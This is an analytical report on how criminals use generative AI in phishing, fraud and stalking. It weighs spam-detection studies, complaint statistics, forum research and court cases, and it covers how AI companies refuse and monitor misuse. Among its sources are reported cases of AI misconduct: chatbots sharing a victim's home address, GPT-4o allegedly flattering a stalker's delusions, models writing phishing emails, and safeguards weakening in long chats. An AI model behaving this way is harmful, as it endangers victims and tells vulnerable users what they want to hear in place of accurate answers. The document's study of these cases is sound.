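Many criminals now use language models, but there is little direct evidence that they have switched to cheap attacks tailored to each victim. Email filters, security companies' reports, victims' complaints and criminals' own conversations each provide only part of the evidence. Filters record a message's wording but not whether it worked. Victims who report their losses seldom know who or what wrote to them.

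### Half of spam and a seventh of business fraud

In one of the first large measurements of AI-written email, researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda analysed unsolicited and malicious emails that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. By the end of that period, AI was writing 51% of the spam, according to TechRadar's *Major spam email warning*. Channel Insider reports a share of 14% for business email compromise.

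Nothing in an email records whether a person or a model wrote it, so the researchers had to estimate these shares. They trained software to detect AI-written text and compared emails from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with later ones. People must have written nearly all the earlier emails, so if a detector flags one of those, it is almost certainly wrong. Researchers can use this error rate to correct the later counts. If a detector flags a share f of new emails, catches a share a of the AI-written ones and wrongly flags a share b of the human-written ones, the true AI share is

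(f − b) / (a − b)

Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written emails and wrongly flags 2% of human-written ones (both rates are invented). If it flags 14% of new emails, the true share of AI-written emails is 13.6%. But people's writing may have changed since 2022, and if the detector now wrongly flags 5% of human-written emails, the true share is only 10.6%. When the detector flags 51%, the same change lowers the true share only from 55.7% to 54.1%. The estimate for business email compromise is therefore the more sensitive of the two to wrongly flagged emails.

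A detector also can't measure how much of the work the model did. A fraudster who asks a model to correct a finished email may leave much the same traces as one who has it write the whole text. The data contain only emails that Barracuda caught, so any that were good enough to get through are missing.

Spammers have more to gain from AI than people who commit business email compromise. Wei Hao, the study's lead author, explains in TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* that attackers mainly use AI to evade spam filters and reduce mistakes. A filter that recognises one message can block every copy, so it helps to have a model reword the text. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) includes spam emails that look like variants of one another, and suggests that attackers test different wordings as advertisers do. Business email compromise involves far fewer messages,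 and some are only a line or two long. An invented example:

> Are you at your desk? I need a payment sent before my flight boards.

Anyone can type a message that short in a few seconds. The hard part is knowing whose name to sign and who handles the payments. The short text also gives a detector very little to analyse.

Others soon repeated the 51% figure inaccurately. TechRadar's headline said AI now generates "almost all of your junk mail". The OECD's *AI Now Generates Majority of Global Spam and Malicious Emails* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, extended the figure to malicious emails in general, although the share for business email compromise was 14%. It also presented the finding as global, but most recipients in the study were in countries where English is widely spoken. The OECD labels the summary as AI-generated.

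### AI wording and tailoring

A model can write a generic message about a missed parcel as easily as a personal email about the recipient's allotment, and a detector would flag both, so the 51% doesn't show how many emails contained facts about the recipient. Evading filters and correcting grammar are just as useful in generic phishing, so most of this AI use probably involved no research on the recipient.

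Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues provide more direct evidence on tailoring. They had language models write test emails from Instagram posts and also assess 6,000 real phishing emails collected by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. The models classified 3,937 of the real emails (65.6%) as spear phishing, but those emails scored only 8.6% for personalisation, compared with 75–92% for the test emails. The models must have used a much broader definition of spear phishing than a message built on facts about one person. Their classifications matched those of two human coders on 198 of 200 emails.

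The collection probably underrepresents tailored phishing because it depends on people noticing and reporting the emails. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, people were less inclined to report the most detailed emails. Some of the real emails sent since 2023 may also be AI-written. Even so, the gap is so wide that most reported phishing is probably still generic.

### EvilTokens

In September 2026, Microsoft and several partners disrupted EvilTokens, a service that rented phishing tools to criminals. Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) says the service combined AI-assisted lures, automated infrastructure and the theft of login tokens, which keep someone signed in. According to IntelFusions' *Microsoft disrupts AI phishing kit that hit 12,000 inboxes* (2026), customers paid $1,500 to start and $500 a month after that. The operator advertised on Telegram, with video tutorials and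 a referral scheme.

The attackers abused a legitimate sign-in method for devices without a proper keyboard, such as smart TVs, where the user approves the device by entering a short code on another device. Victims entered a code on Microsoft's genuine website without realising they were approving the attacker's sign-in, so multifactor authentication didn't protect them.

Human criminals built the service, sold it and supported its customers. AI helped write the lures, but the service also came with 44 ready-made email themes. One message Microsoft observed was headed "Action Required: Password Expiration", which could be sent to anyone with an account. The most personalised use of AI came after the break-in, when it was used to read the stolen mailbox and identify who in the company could move money.

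Herley's targeted attackers had to judge from outside who was worth the effort, but an attacker with EvilTokens could break in with a fairly generic message and look for valuable people once inside. Microsoft counted more than 12,000 compromised inboxes at over 10,000 organisations, little more than one inbox per organisation, which suggests that customers sent their messages widely. The count doesn't show how many of those break-ins led to a payment.

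An EvilTokens customer could start for less than a tenth of the $16,120 that Heiding and colleagues allowed for building their own system, although the two systems do different things.

### Two figures without a clear source

SC Media's *EvilTokens phishing service scales attacks 1,380% with AI integration* (2026) reports that EvilTokens increased its attacks by 1,380% in early 2026 compared with the previous year, largely because of AI. SC Media took the figure from Fadilpašić's TechRadar article, *'Organised crime operating like a tech startup'* (2026), and both the figure and the description of the service seem to come from the security company Huntress.

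A rise of 1,380% means almost 15 times as many attacks. But Microsoft says EvilTokens appeared only in February 2026, so it had no attacks in the previous year to compare with. Huntress may have counted a whole type of phishing that includes EvilTokens. SC Media gives no starting number, and a rise from 10 attacks to 148 would produce the same percentage as one from 10,000 to 148,000. A rise in attacks also doesn't show that AI caused it, because the sign-in trick and the rental model would attract customers without AI.

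Microsoft's widely quoted 2025 comparison gives a 54% click rate for AI phishing and 12% for ordinary phishing. Heiding and colleagues found the same rates in their experiment with 101 volunteers, so Microsoft was almost certainly restating those results rather than describing the mail it handles.

Security companies see attacks that nobody else sees, but they also sell protection against them. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) warn that these companies have an incentive to present small-scale experiments as a major phenomenon. The paper also discusses a case reported by Anthropic, in which a group used a coding assistant to run ordinary open-source hacking tools on a larger scale. The case involved espionage rather than fraud, and critics have suggested that the attempts often failed.

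### What victims report

In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints with losses of $20.877 billion, and losses were 26% higher than the year before. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) has a new label, "AI Related", which covers 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses. The AI-related share varies widely between types of crime.

| Type of crime | All complaints | Complaints mentioning AI | Share of complaints | Share of losses |
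|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% | 4.3% |

The label means only that the information reported mentions AI. It could therefore cover a loss to a fake company promising "AI-powered trading" even if the fraudsters used no AI. This may inflate the figure for investment fraud, which accounts for 71% of the losses under the label.

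In other cases the label must miss a lot. Victims might discover that a video of a celebrity was fake, or notice that a face and voice were out of step, but a well-written email contains no such clue. The study of Barracuda's data put AI's share of business email compromise messages at 14%, about 25 times the share of complaints that mention it. The two figures measure different things, because the first counts emails that a filter caught and the second counts mostly frauds that somebody noticed too late. Even so, most victims probably could not have known that AI was used.

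The FBI also thinks many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. It bases this on the fact that investment complaints mentioning AI involved $632 million, while all investment fraud cost more than $8 billion. The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison doesn't demonstrate it, because the same gap would appear if most investment fraudsters weren't using AI.

The listed types of crime account for only 13,496 of the 22,364 AI complaints. The FBI's main table has a similar gap, with types for about 768,000 of the million complaints, so the FBI probably didn't assign a type to every case. As a result, the shares in the table above could be somewhat too low or too high.

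The label is also too new to show a trend, but data on phishing complaints as a whole go back further. There were 41% fewer complaints in 2025 than in 2021, which is probably the year Heiding and colleagues' $136 payoff is based on. Total losses were almost five times as high, though, averaging $1,127 per complaint. At that average and Heiding and colleagues' middle conversion rate, a click would be worth about $26 instead of $3.20.

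Complaints may have fallen and losses risen because attackers moved to better-targeted messages, or because people stopped reporting phishing that hadn't cost them anything. The categories in the two years also aren't identical, and the counts can jump for no obvious reason. Among people aged 60 and over, phishing complaints rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025. A change in attackers' methods is unlikely to explain such a steep rise on its own.

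The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion, up from 2.6 million reports and just over $12 billion in 2024. People lost the most in 2025, $7.9 billion, to investment scams. Imposter scams, in which someone poses as a bank, a company or an official, cost them $3.5 billion, nearly three times as much as in 2020, according to the FTC. The agency's testimony to Congress has no separate category for AI. The FTC's database includes reports from other government agencies, so adding its total to the FBI's would probably count some losses twice.

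Both agencies rely on people to report fraud. The FTC has estimated that fraud cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, including unreported cases, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. That is about 16 times the losses reported for 2024, and such a large adjustment leaves a lot of room for error.

The Consumer Federation of America (2026) makes a similar correction, estimating that online scams and crimes really cost Americans $148.2 billion in 2025. A summary of the estimate, beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), says that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion". The $148.2 billion is 7.1 times the FBI's total. The FBI recorded $893 million in losses from complaints that mention AI, and multiplying that by 7.1 gives $6.3 billion. The same multiplier reproduces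 the federation's figure for cryptocurrency losses. The $6.3 billion is therefore almost certainly the FBI's AI figure, scaled up on the assumption that victims report these cases as often as any other. It is also part of the $148.2 billion rather than an addition to it, because the FBI attaches the AI label to complaints it has already counted.

### What criminals tell each other

Hughes and colleagues looked at the attackers' side, using posts from underground forums held by the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre. They searched for words such as "GPT" and "Claude" and found 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and December 2025. Software sorted the threads by topic, and the researchers studied 3,203 threads closely. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

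Researchers found a lot of interest in AI but little change in how people hacked. Beginners still preferred ready-made scripts to AI-written code they couldn't repair, while skilled programmers used chatbots much as they had used search engines. Most people who tried chatbots sold for crime were disappointed. The sellers of one admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

The study's general message is "don't panic", but its sceptical findings are mainly about code, which nobody needed in order to write a personal email. Hughes and colleagues say that AI has had a much larger role in producing convincing phishing emails, conversations, images and audio than in hacking itself. One forum user who warned that AI was eroding programmers' skills added that it seemed viable for phishing.

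Romance scammers on the forums used models to chat with more victims at once, or to make their conversations with a few people more convincing. One described answering messages in a cloned voice and occasionally making deepfake video calls. But others complained that automated chats had made people suspicious, and that some potential victims now preferred to talk to a chatbot. Hughes and colleagues saw some scammers move towards fewer, more carefully handled conversations for more money. If this shift spreads, automation could make human correspondents more valuable for a while.

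In a further sample running to July 2026, the researchers found that many forum users had started using Claude for general programming. They treated it as a normal tool, not a way to get rich quickly. Users often announced that they had finished a project with AI, then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), which splits fraud into six stages from preparation to taking the money, found a similar divide on Dread, a dark web forum. Most discussion of AI concerned the preparatory stage of acquiring capabilities, where posts about it attracted no more attention than other posts, which suggests it had become routine. In the stages of carrying out the fraud and extracting the money, only 8 of more than 1,000 recorded events involved AI. The first came 18 months after ChatGPT's release in one stage and 27 months after in the other. This fits Herley's view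 that turning stolen access into money is the bottleneck, although criminals may also be less willing to discuss that part in public.

Open forums are a poor place to observe professional fraud. Hughes and colleagues expected a successful AI technique to leave signs such as guides, tools or services for sale, but they acknowledge that this trade may have moved to Telegram and similar places. EvilTokens sold its service on Telegram. The scam-compound workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed were already using ChatGPT to write replies suited to each victim, which is a kind of tailoring.

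### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. They had spent months getting in through fake job interviews, a tampered developer tool and Binance's own internal AI tools, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026). Betz's *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B heist* (2026) reports that a compromised employee computer linked a fake interview to an internal AI tool.

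Ori Segal, a security executive interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, argues that this was not an AI-personalised attack, although it involved both AI and a deception aimed at particular people. Segal says the sham interviews and the other steps needed no AI, and that the novelty was "not that the attacker had AI" but that the victim did. The hackers turned a tool that Binance had installed for its own staff against the company.

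Segal argues that the interviews could have worked without AI. A model may still have written some of the messages, but that would have made little difference to the economics. The theft was worth more than twice the total Americans reported losing to business email compromise in 2025, so the hackers could afford months of skilled human work on a handful of employees. Herley's 2010 theory predicted that such a rich and visible target would attract this much effort.

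## Generative tools in stalking and harassment

Most stalkers aren't after money, so the price of a tailored email and the value of a click explain little of their behaviour. Court records from 2025 and 2026 describe men who used, or allegedly used, generative AI to make fake sexual images, to run chatbots in a victim's name and to get encouragement. In every case, a person chose the victims and did most of the harassing.

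### One victim and no need for a profit

Heiding and colleagues' formula counts the attacker's time as a cost, but a stalker may value the contact itself or the control it brings. A click rate also means little when there is only one victim, because a stalker who gets no answer can write again.

Stalkers also have limited time, may lack the skill that some kinds of harassment require, and may fear that the victim or the police will identify them.

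According to KIRO 7's *Man sentenced to 80 months in cyberstalking case made 600 harassing calls* (2026), prosecutors said Percy Bryant called the victim about 600 times in one week. For someone awake 16 hours a day, that is a call every 11 minutes. A person could do this by hand, so a large number of calls or messages isn't evidence of AI. Software could continue the harassment while the stalker is asleep or at work.

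AI probably makes the biggest difference by reducing the skill that stalking and harassment require. Faking a photograph convincingly used to take practice, and so did writing like a psychologist or like a stranger from another country. Generative tools can now do these things on request. This may matter most for people who would otherwise have given up. Someone furious after a break-up might calm down before learning to edit photographs, but an app can produce a fake while they are still angry.

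It is less clear how generative tools affect stalkers' fear of discovery. A model can reword a message so that it no longer sounds like a former partner, and a synthetic voice can disguise a caller. But using a commercial chatbot leaves a record with the company that runs it. In August 2026, a Florida man whom ChatGPT had flagged pleaded guilty in a stalking case (Colton, 2026, *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case*).

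### Finding and following the victim

Face search and location inference could help a stalker find someone who has moved, and a chatbot with web search can produce a home address. The documented cases mostly involve older methods. James Florence, a Massachusetts man who spent 16 years harassing women he knew, set up alerts on a data-aggregating website to learn when the biographical details of two of them changed. He admitted this in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), which accompanied his guilty plea. He also broke into victims' online accounts, and neither method required a language model.

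The case of Strahler, an Ohio man, is better known for its fake images, but he also quoted women's home addresses in his threats and found their mothers' contact details and pictures online. Prosecutors have not said that he used AI for that research.

The UK domestic abuse charity Refuge describes a woman it calls Mina, who left her smartwatch behind when she fled her abuser. He got into the cloud accounts linked to the watch and found her emergency accommodation. After she moved to another refuge, a private investigator he had hired found her again, and Refuge suspects that technology helped with this too. Refuge tells her story in a warning about AI and wearable devices, but the details it gives are about account access and a hired investigator.

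An AI agent might do some of that searcher's work for people who can't afford to hire one. But agents like the one Chen and colleagues built rely on public web pages, and someone living in a refuge has good reason to stay off them. An agent would be more useful for finding the relatives and friends who might know where the person went.

### Writing under many names

Jason Subirana of New Hampshire spent five years posing as a stalker he had invented, using anonymous phone numbers and email accounts. He had been in relationships with all three women he targeted, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Dover Man Sentenced to 41 Months in Federal Prison* (2025). The scheme, as the announcement describes it, required no technology beyond those numbers and accounts.

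James Strahler used a similar disguise. Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims* describes how he sent a woman in Ohio texts from unknown numbers, then violent voicemails and nude images of her. He was also one of the friends she confided in, and he was especially sympathetic, offering to leave his phone on so that she could always reach him. Later she got calls that appeared to come from her bosses' numbers.

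*First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026), citing the *Columbus Dispatch*, reports that the woman and her mother received 31 calls and texts in nine days. One person could manage that volume, three or four messages a day, without automation. A language model could have written both the threats and the sympathetic replies and kept the two voices distinct, but the published accounts link Strahler's use of AI to images, not to his texts.

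Florence used 62 accounts on nearly 30 platforms, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (2025). That averages about four new accounts a year over 16 years, which one person could easily have opened without software.

In Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a civil complaint filed in San Francisco in April, a woman alleges that her former boyfriend had ChatGPT write dozens of "psychological reports" about her, which he distributed to humiliate and isolate her. According to the complaint, the harassment reached her parents, oldest friends and professional contacts. One report gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96% and her 26%. Several supposedly followed a clinical citation style that doesn't exist.

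If the allegations are true, the model helped the user more with skill than with volume. Angry former partners can write dozens of accusations unaided, but few could present them as a clinical assessment with scoring tables. A friend who would dismiss an angry email might take such a document more seriously. The writer also doesn't have to argue the case, because the verdict seems to come from an impartial expert.

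### Chatbots that invited strangers to a woman's home

Florence had impersonated women long before he used chatbots. In 2017 he advertised for casual sex on the classifieds site Craigslist, posing as one of his victims, whom the court documents call Victim 1. He also built a profile of another woman on an interactive platform, with invented sexual preferences and her real address. Much of this kind of harassment comes from strangers who believe the woman has invited them or who enjoy frightening her, so the stalker never has to contact her himself.

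Between about September 2023 and July 2024, Florence made at least three AI chatbots in Victim 1's name on two platforms. He gave them her personal and professional details, which they used in sexually explicit conversations with strangers. If someone asked where she lived, a chatbot could give her real home address and add "Why don't you come over?" According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plymouth Man Agrees to Plead Guilty*, the chatbots were programmed to converse by text or voice.

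A stalker has to answer the messages that a fake profile receives, whereas a chatbot can answer everyone at any hour. Chatbots come closest to automated harassment of all the uses of AI in these cases. Florence chose the victim, supplied the facts and set up the chatbots, but he didn't have to be present for the conversations.

It is hard to tell how much harm the chatbots added. Victim 1 received dozens of distressing texts, emails and calls from strangers, but these could have come from any of the 15 or more websites where Florence had also posted her name, pictures or personal details.

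He began using the chatbots in the last year of a campaign against her that had started in January 2014. By then he had spent years harassing women he knew without generative tools. He stole their underwear and posted photographs of it, took over their accounts and opened others in their names. In 2011, long before image generators were available, he was already sending himself altered nude images of one woman. The Justice Department describes the later images as "AI-generated or photoshopped" but does not say how many were of each kind.

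Florence was an IT professional who had spent ten years at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre. He hid his identity with privacy software, foreign email providers and overseas websites. He therefore needed AI less than most people would to make fakes or stay anonymous, and the chatbots mainly saved him time.

He pleaded guilty in April 2025 to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child sexual abuse material. In July 2025 a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison, followed by ten years of supervised release. Some of his fake accounts were still visible in February 2025, five months after his arrest, and many of the women were still getting messages from strangers when he was sentenced. An ordinary web page can also keep the harassment going without further action by its author.

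### Sexual images made by AI

Making a fake nude now takes little skill and often requires only a photograph of the victim fully clothed, which a former partner or classmate usually has. Beck reports that in July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney demanded that Apple and Google remove from their app stores 13 apps that create such images.

Strahler harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025. He had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. He used AI to make sexual videos of at least one woman with her father and sent them to her co-workers. He also threatened to circulate fake images of women unless their mothers sent him nude photographs of themselves.

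He posted more than 700 images, some of real victims and some of animated characters, to a website dedicated to child sexual abuse. If he made them all during those seven months, he averaged about three a day, in addition to the calls, voicemails and texts. Someone editing photographs by hand would have struggled to keep up that pace.

The fakes didn't have to be convincing to do harm. The first woman could tell the images of her were false because they looked glossy and mismatched and the body wasn't hers. But she couldn't be sure what her colleagues would think, and even people who know an image is fake have still seen it. Strahler also mixed the fakes with real pictures, including some she had never seen of herself changing clothes and using the bathroom at home. Unlike fakes, real pictures like these show that someone has been watching.

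Using AI did not keep Strahler from being discovered. Police questioned him two days after the first woman went to them, and he admitted sending the messages. They arrested him and served him with an order not to contact her, but three months later one of her co-workers began to receive the images. He pleaded guilty in April 2026, and in September a judge sentenced him to 15 years. The sentence also covers obscene images he had made using the faces of local boys.

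A federal cyberstalking case involves similar tools but has not led to a conviction. In *New York Man Faces Federal Cyberstalking Charge After Posting AI-Generated Nude Images* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that between January and March 2025 a New York man, now 21, repeatedly posted AI-generated nude images of a college student in Georgia, some from accounts that appeared to be the student's own.

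The rest of the alleged campaign relied on older methods. Prosecutors say the man sent racist messages to student groups while posing as the victim, and told others in the community that the victim was racist. He allegedly also used an online forum to direct people to the false posts. Prosecutors count more than a dozen messages with AI nudes and racist comments over three months, which one person could easily post by hand. They attribute the images to AI, but not the messages or the accounts.

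A grand jury indicted the man on 3 June 2026 on one count of cyberstalking, and he appeared in court a week later. He is presumed innocent.

Image tools also make it easier to harass many people at once. Beck describes charges against a 20-year-old in Texas who allegedly published about 113 albums with at least 50 female victims, some based on high school graduation pictures. If the allegations are true, he behaved more like a spammer than a stalker fixed on one person. Each image would have taken so little effort that he would not have needed to choose among the people whose photographs he had.

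### A chatbot that encourages an obsession

Brett Dadig, a would-be influencer from near Pittsburgh, stalked 11 women in several states. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Whitehall Borough Resident Charged with Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking and Threats* (2025), he followed the advice of an AI chatbot when he tried to meet women at gyms. He then threatened and harassed them on social media, on his podcast and by phone.

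Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the Haters, Indictment Says* reports the indictment's account of ChatGPT, which Dadig called his "therapist" and "best friend". The chatbot allegedly told him that he might meet his future wife at a gym, that he should keep messaging women, and that he should keep broadcasting so that she could recognise him. It also allegedly encouraged the podcast because "haters" would bring in money.

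Dadig did the stalking himself, turning up uninvited at women's homes and workplaces, following them from work, photographing them and publishing their names and locations. When gyms in one city banned him, he moved on to another city. He is not accused of using the chatbot to find a particular woman or write a threat.

Much of the evidence for what ChatGPT allegedly told him comes from his own podcast and posts. Someone boasting about a chatbot's replies is likely to repeat the flattering parts and leave out any warnings, and nobody can judge the advice properly without the whole conversation. The conversation may have looked ordinary. "Go where people share your interests" is standard dating advice, but it becomes dangerous when the person asking is already harassing women at gyms, and a chatbot might have no information about the harassment unless the user mentioned it.

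Dadig pleaded guilty to 11 counts on 19 March 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026). WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026) reports that a judge sentenced him in October to nearly four years in prison. The plea establishes that he stalked the women, but not what ChatGPT told him or whether he would have behaved differently without it.

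Dadig's behaviour has other possible explanations. His lawyer told the court that he had been severely ill, with a diagnosis of bipolar disorder and three hospital stays in the autumn of 2025, the Pittsburgh news outlet TribLive reported. Court Watch reports that gyms began banning him for harassing women in the summer of 2024, about a year before the conduct he admitted.

The woman suing OpenAI makes a stronger claim about cause. She alleges that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, deepened her former boyfriend's delusions, rated him "a level 10 in sanity" and described her attempts to get him help as abuse. When she urged him in July 2025 to see a professional, he replied that he knew nobody qualified to judge him and that ChatGPT had listened to him when no person did. Her account is more informative than Dadig's boasts because she has his emails and the reports he sent her.

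But she hasn't seen his chat logs, so it is unclear whether the model led him on or he reworded his questions until he got the answers he wanted. His email gives some support to the second explanation. He wrote that ChatGPT used to tell him he was "metabolically broken" and changed its assessment only after "thousands of hours" of his input. Even if he did wear it down, a chatbot that eventually agrees with a persistent user is a poor source of advice for someone with a fixation. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* quotes a statement from OpenAI, which said it had continued to strengthen the chatbot's responses in sensitive moments, with help from mental health clinicians.

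Two cases can't establish that chatbots make people stalk. Court Watch cites a *WIRED* report, based on OpenAI's estimates, that about 560,000 people a week may send ChatGPT messages that indicate mania or psychosis. Among so many people, some will be stalkers even if the chatbot has no influence on them. Chatbots could still plausibly contribute, because friends and relatives tend to tire of an obsession or argue against it, while a chatbot will discuss it for as long as the user likes. OpenAI has also acknowledged that GPT-4o agreed with people too readily.

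### Automated or assisted?

All four cases are better described as "AI-assisted" than "automated". In an autonomous stalking campaign, software would decide what to do next and do it without a person approving each step, which didn't happen in any of these cases. Strahler made images with AI and sent them himself. Dadig took advice from AI and then drove to the gym himself. The New York man allegedly posted AI images from accounts that he ran. Florence's chatbots held conversations without him, but they didn't look for new facts about Victim 1, open accounts or choose whom to approach.

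The records are also old by the standards of AI. The conduct in the Georgia case ended in March 2025, and the indictment followed 15 months later. The conduct in all these criminal cases had ended by November 2025, and agents have become much more capable since then. An agent could probably now monitor someone's public accounts and draft a message after every new post. If anyone has used one this way, the evidence may not appear in court until 2027 or later.

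The stalkers who reach court are also not typical. Beck observes that prosecutors have so far used the new federal law on intimate images against the most prolific and persistent offenders. Someone who makes one fake image of a former partner and stops is less likely to face federal charges. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reports that experts warn cases involving abusive AI are increasingly difficult to prosecute. Court cases therefore show how some stalkers have used AI, but they can't be used to estimate how many do.

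### What victims and helplines can see

Refuge's specialist team for technology-facilitated and economic abuse received 967 referrals between April 2025 and March 2026, up from 542 the year before, according to Today's Family Lawyer's *Refuge data reveals 78% rise in tech and economic abuse referrals*. Economic abuse, such as forcing a partner into debt, accounts for part of the rise. The share of people reporting it went from 37% to 43%, or from about 200 people to about 416. Referrals without any economic abuse rose by roughly 60%, from about 341 to about 551.

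That is still a steep rise, but it doesn't measure AI use. Refuge's staff describe health trackers that reveal someone's location or fertility data and smart glasses used for hidden recording, neither of which requires generative AI. The rise may also reflect greater awareness of the team or more referrals from other services. The figures cover only people who reached one charity's specialist team, so they don't measure how common stalking is in the population.

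Asking victims would reveal some uses of AI better than others. A woman who receives a fake nude of herself can report it, and one whom a chatbot is impersonating may find out when strangers it has talked to contact her. But victims can't tell whether a model wrote a threatening text or helped the stalker find their new address. Someone who gets messages from a false identity can describe it without knowing how the stalker created it.

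Some victims don't know who is stalking them. One of the women Florence targeted had known him for almost 20 years and considered him a close friend for much of that time, and Strahler's first victim turned to him for comfort. In such cases the best evidence about AI use is on the stalker's devices and in AI companies' records, which researchers running surveys and helpline staff usually can't access.

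### Could anyone measure the difference?

The phishing experiments compared AI-written and human-written emails by sending both to similar people. Researchers can't test stalking this way because its harm is fear and distress that build up over months, and no ethics committee would let them inflict that on people who hadn't agreed to it. People who had agreed would know that the stranger watching them was a researcher, which would remove most of their reason to be afraid. Researchers also can't give AI tools to a random half of a group of stalkers and withhold them from the rest.

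That leaves comparisons between real cases, such as the following convictions. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Man Sentenced for Extensive Cyberstalking and Threats Campaign* describes the oldest, in which a man was arrested in 2018, years before today's chatbots.

| Convicted man | Length of campaign | Women targeted | Reported use of AI | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byron Cardozo | 18 months | 1 | None | 70 months |
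| Jason Subirana | 5 years | 3 | None | 41 months |
| Brett Dadig | About 7 months | 11 | Advice and encouragement | Nearly 4 years |
| James Strahler | About 7 months | At least 6 | Sexual images | 15 years |
| James Florence | 16 years | More than a dozen | Chatbots and some images | 9 years |

The men who used AI targeted more women, but that doesn't show that AI widened their reach. Florence had begun harassing several of his victims by 2013, a decade before his first chatbot, and Dadig found women by travelling from gym to gym. The two longest prison sentences also cover offences involving sexual images of children, so their length doesn't show how much worse AI made the stalking. Only Strahler's case shows a fairly direct link between AI and the amount of material one man could produce.

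A larger study of police files could do better if it matched cases by the type of stalking and the relationship between stalker and victim, then compared how long the harassment lasted, how many other people it involved and whether the victim had to move house. Stalkers who take up AI may still be more obsessive or already more skilled with computers, which would make the tools look more harmful than they are. Florence was both, and he had been stalking women for about 15 years before he made his first chatbot.

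## How AI companies refuse, detect and report misuse

A company that runs a chatbot can train the model to refuse harmful requests, and it can monitor accounts for suspicious patterns. It can also ban users, alert someone or go to the police. Refusal does little against phishing, because a fraudulent email and an honest one can be word for word the same. Monitoring catches more, but only among people who use the company's service. In 2026 one report to the police led a Florida man who had stalked his former girlfriend to plead guilty.

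### When the honest email is the same email

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to polish this message:

> Hi Tom, our supplier has changed banks. Please use the account details below for Friday's payment. Sorry about the short notice.

Companies send emails with bank details for paying a supplier every day, and so do criminals who commit business email compromise. The email is fraudulent if the account belongs to someone other than the supplier, but the text doesn't show who owns the account. A model that refused every request to write such an email would be useless to an accounts department, and one that asked about the user's intentions could not verify the answer.

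Requests to research a person are just as ambiguous, because a salesperson preparing for a meeting wants much the same profile as a phisher. In 2024 tests by Heiding and colleagues, safeguards didn't reliably stop models from writing phishing emails, and the models never refused to research someone. The researchers suggest that safety training works less well when a model acts as an agent. The models may also have complied because the requests looked harmless, as most searches for a person are. Newer models may refuse more often, though Grok was still giving reporters private home addresses in December 2025.

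Refusal works better when the request itself shows the harm, as with a threat or a fake nude of a real person. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users, probably in China, who asked ChatGPT for insulting comments about the dissident Li Ying. The model refused to write personal attacks. Other users asked it to design a system to collect "harmful" posts by "key persons". It gave them about 500 words on storing and managing data but no ideas for collecting it.

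OpenAI's rules cover threats, intimidation, harassment and illicit activity, according to its statement *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The statement gives no refusal rates for fraud, harassment or surveillance. A refusal rate for phishing would be hard to interpret anyway, because a model could refuse every request that announced a fraud and still write a phishing email for someone who didn't reveal its purpose.

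### What an account's history reveals

An AI company can detect phishing that its model may miss, because the company can see all of an account's requests, while a model answering a single request may see only that one. One email to someone about their allotment rent looks ordinary, but an account that writes 300 such emails in an afternoon, each to a different person and under a different sender's name, is probably running a phishing campaign.

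OpenAI scans for patterns of misuse with several kinds of software, including classifiers, which sort text into categories, and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. When the software flags something, trained staff review it in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time.

Some users expose their own misuse through their requests. One group in the report on Chinese operations had ChatGPT edit work reports that described its aims and how to keep Facebook from noticing its accounts. These work reports revealed more than any of the comments or cartoons it requested. OpenAI has also banned accounts used for romance scams and for posing as law firms, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026).

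Stalkers are harder to find this way because they have one victim and may make few requests. The most obvious sign is that they keep bringing up the same person, but many people do that after a break-up, and most of them are only unhappy. Stalkers' conversations can also be very long, and CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports OpenAI's admission that its safeguards may weaken in long chats. OpenAI has since said that ChatGPT has become better at recognising warning signs that build up over a long conversation or across several.

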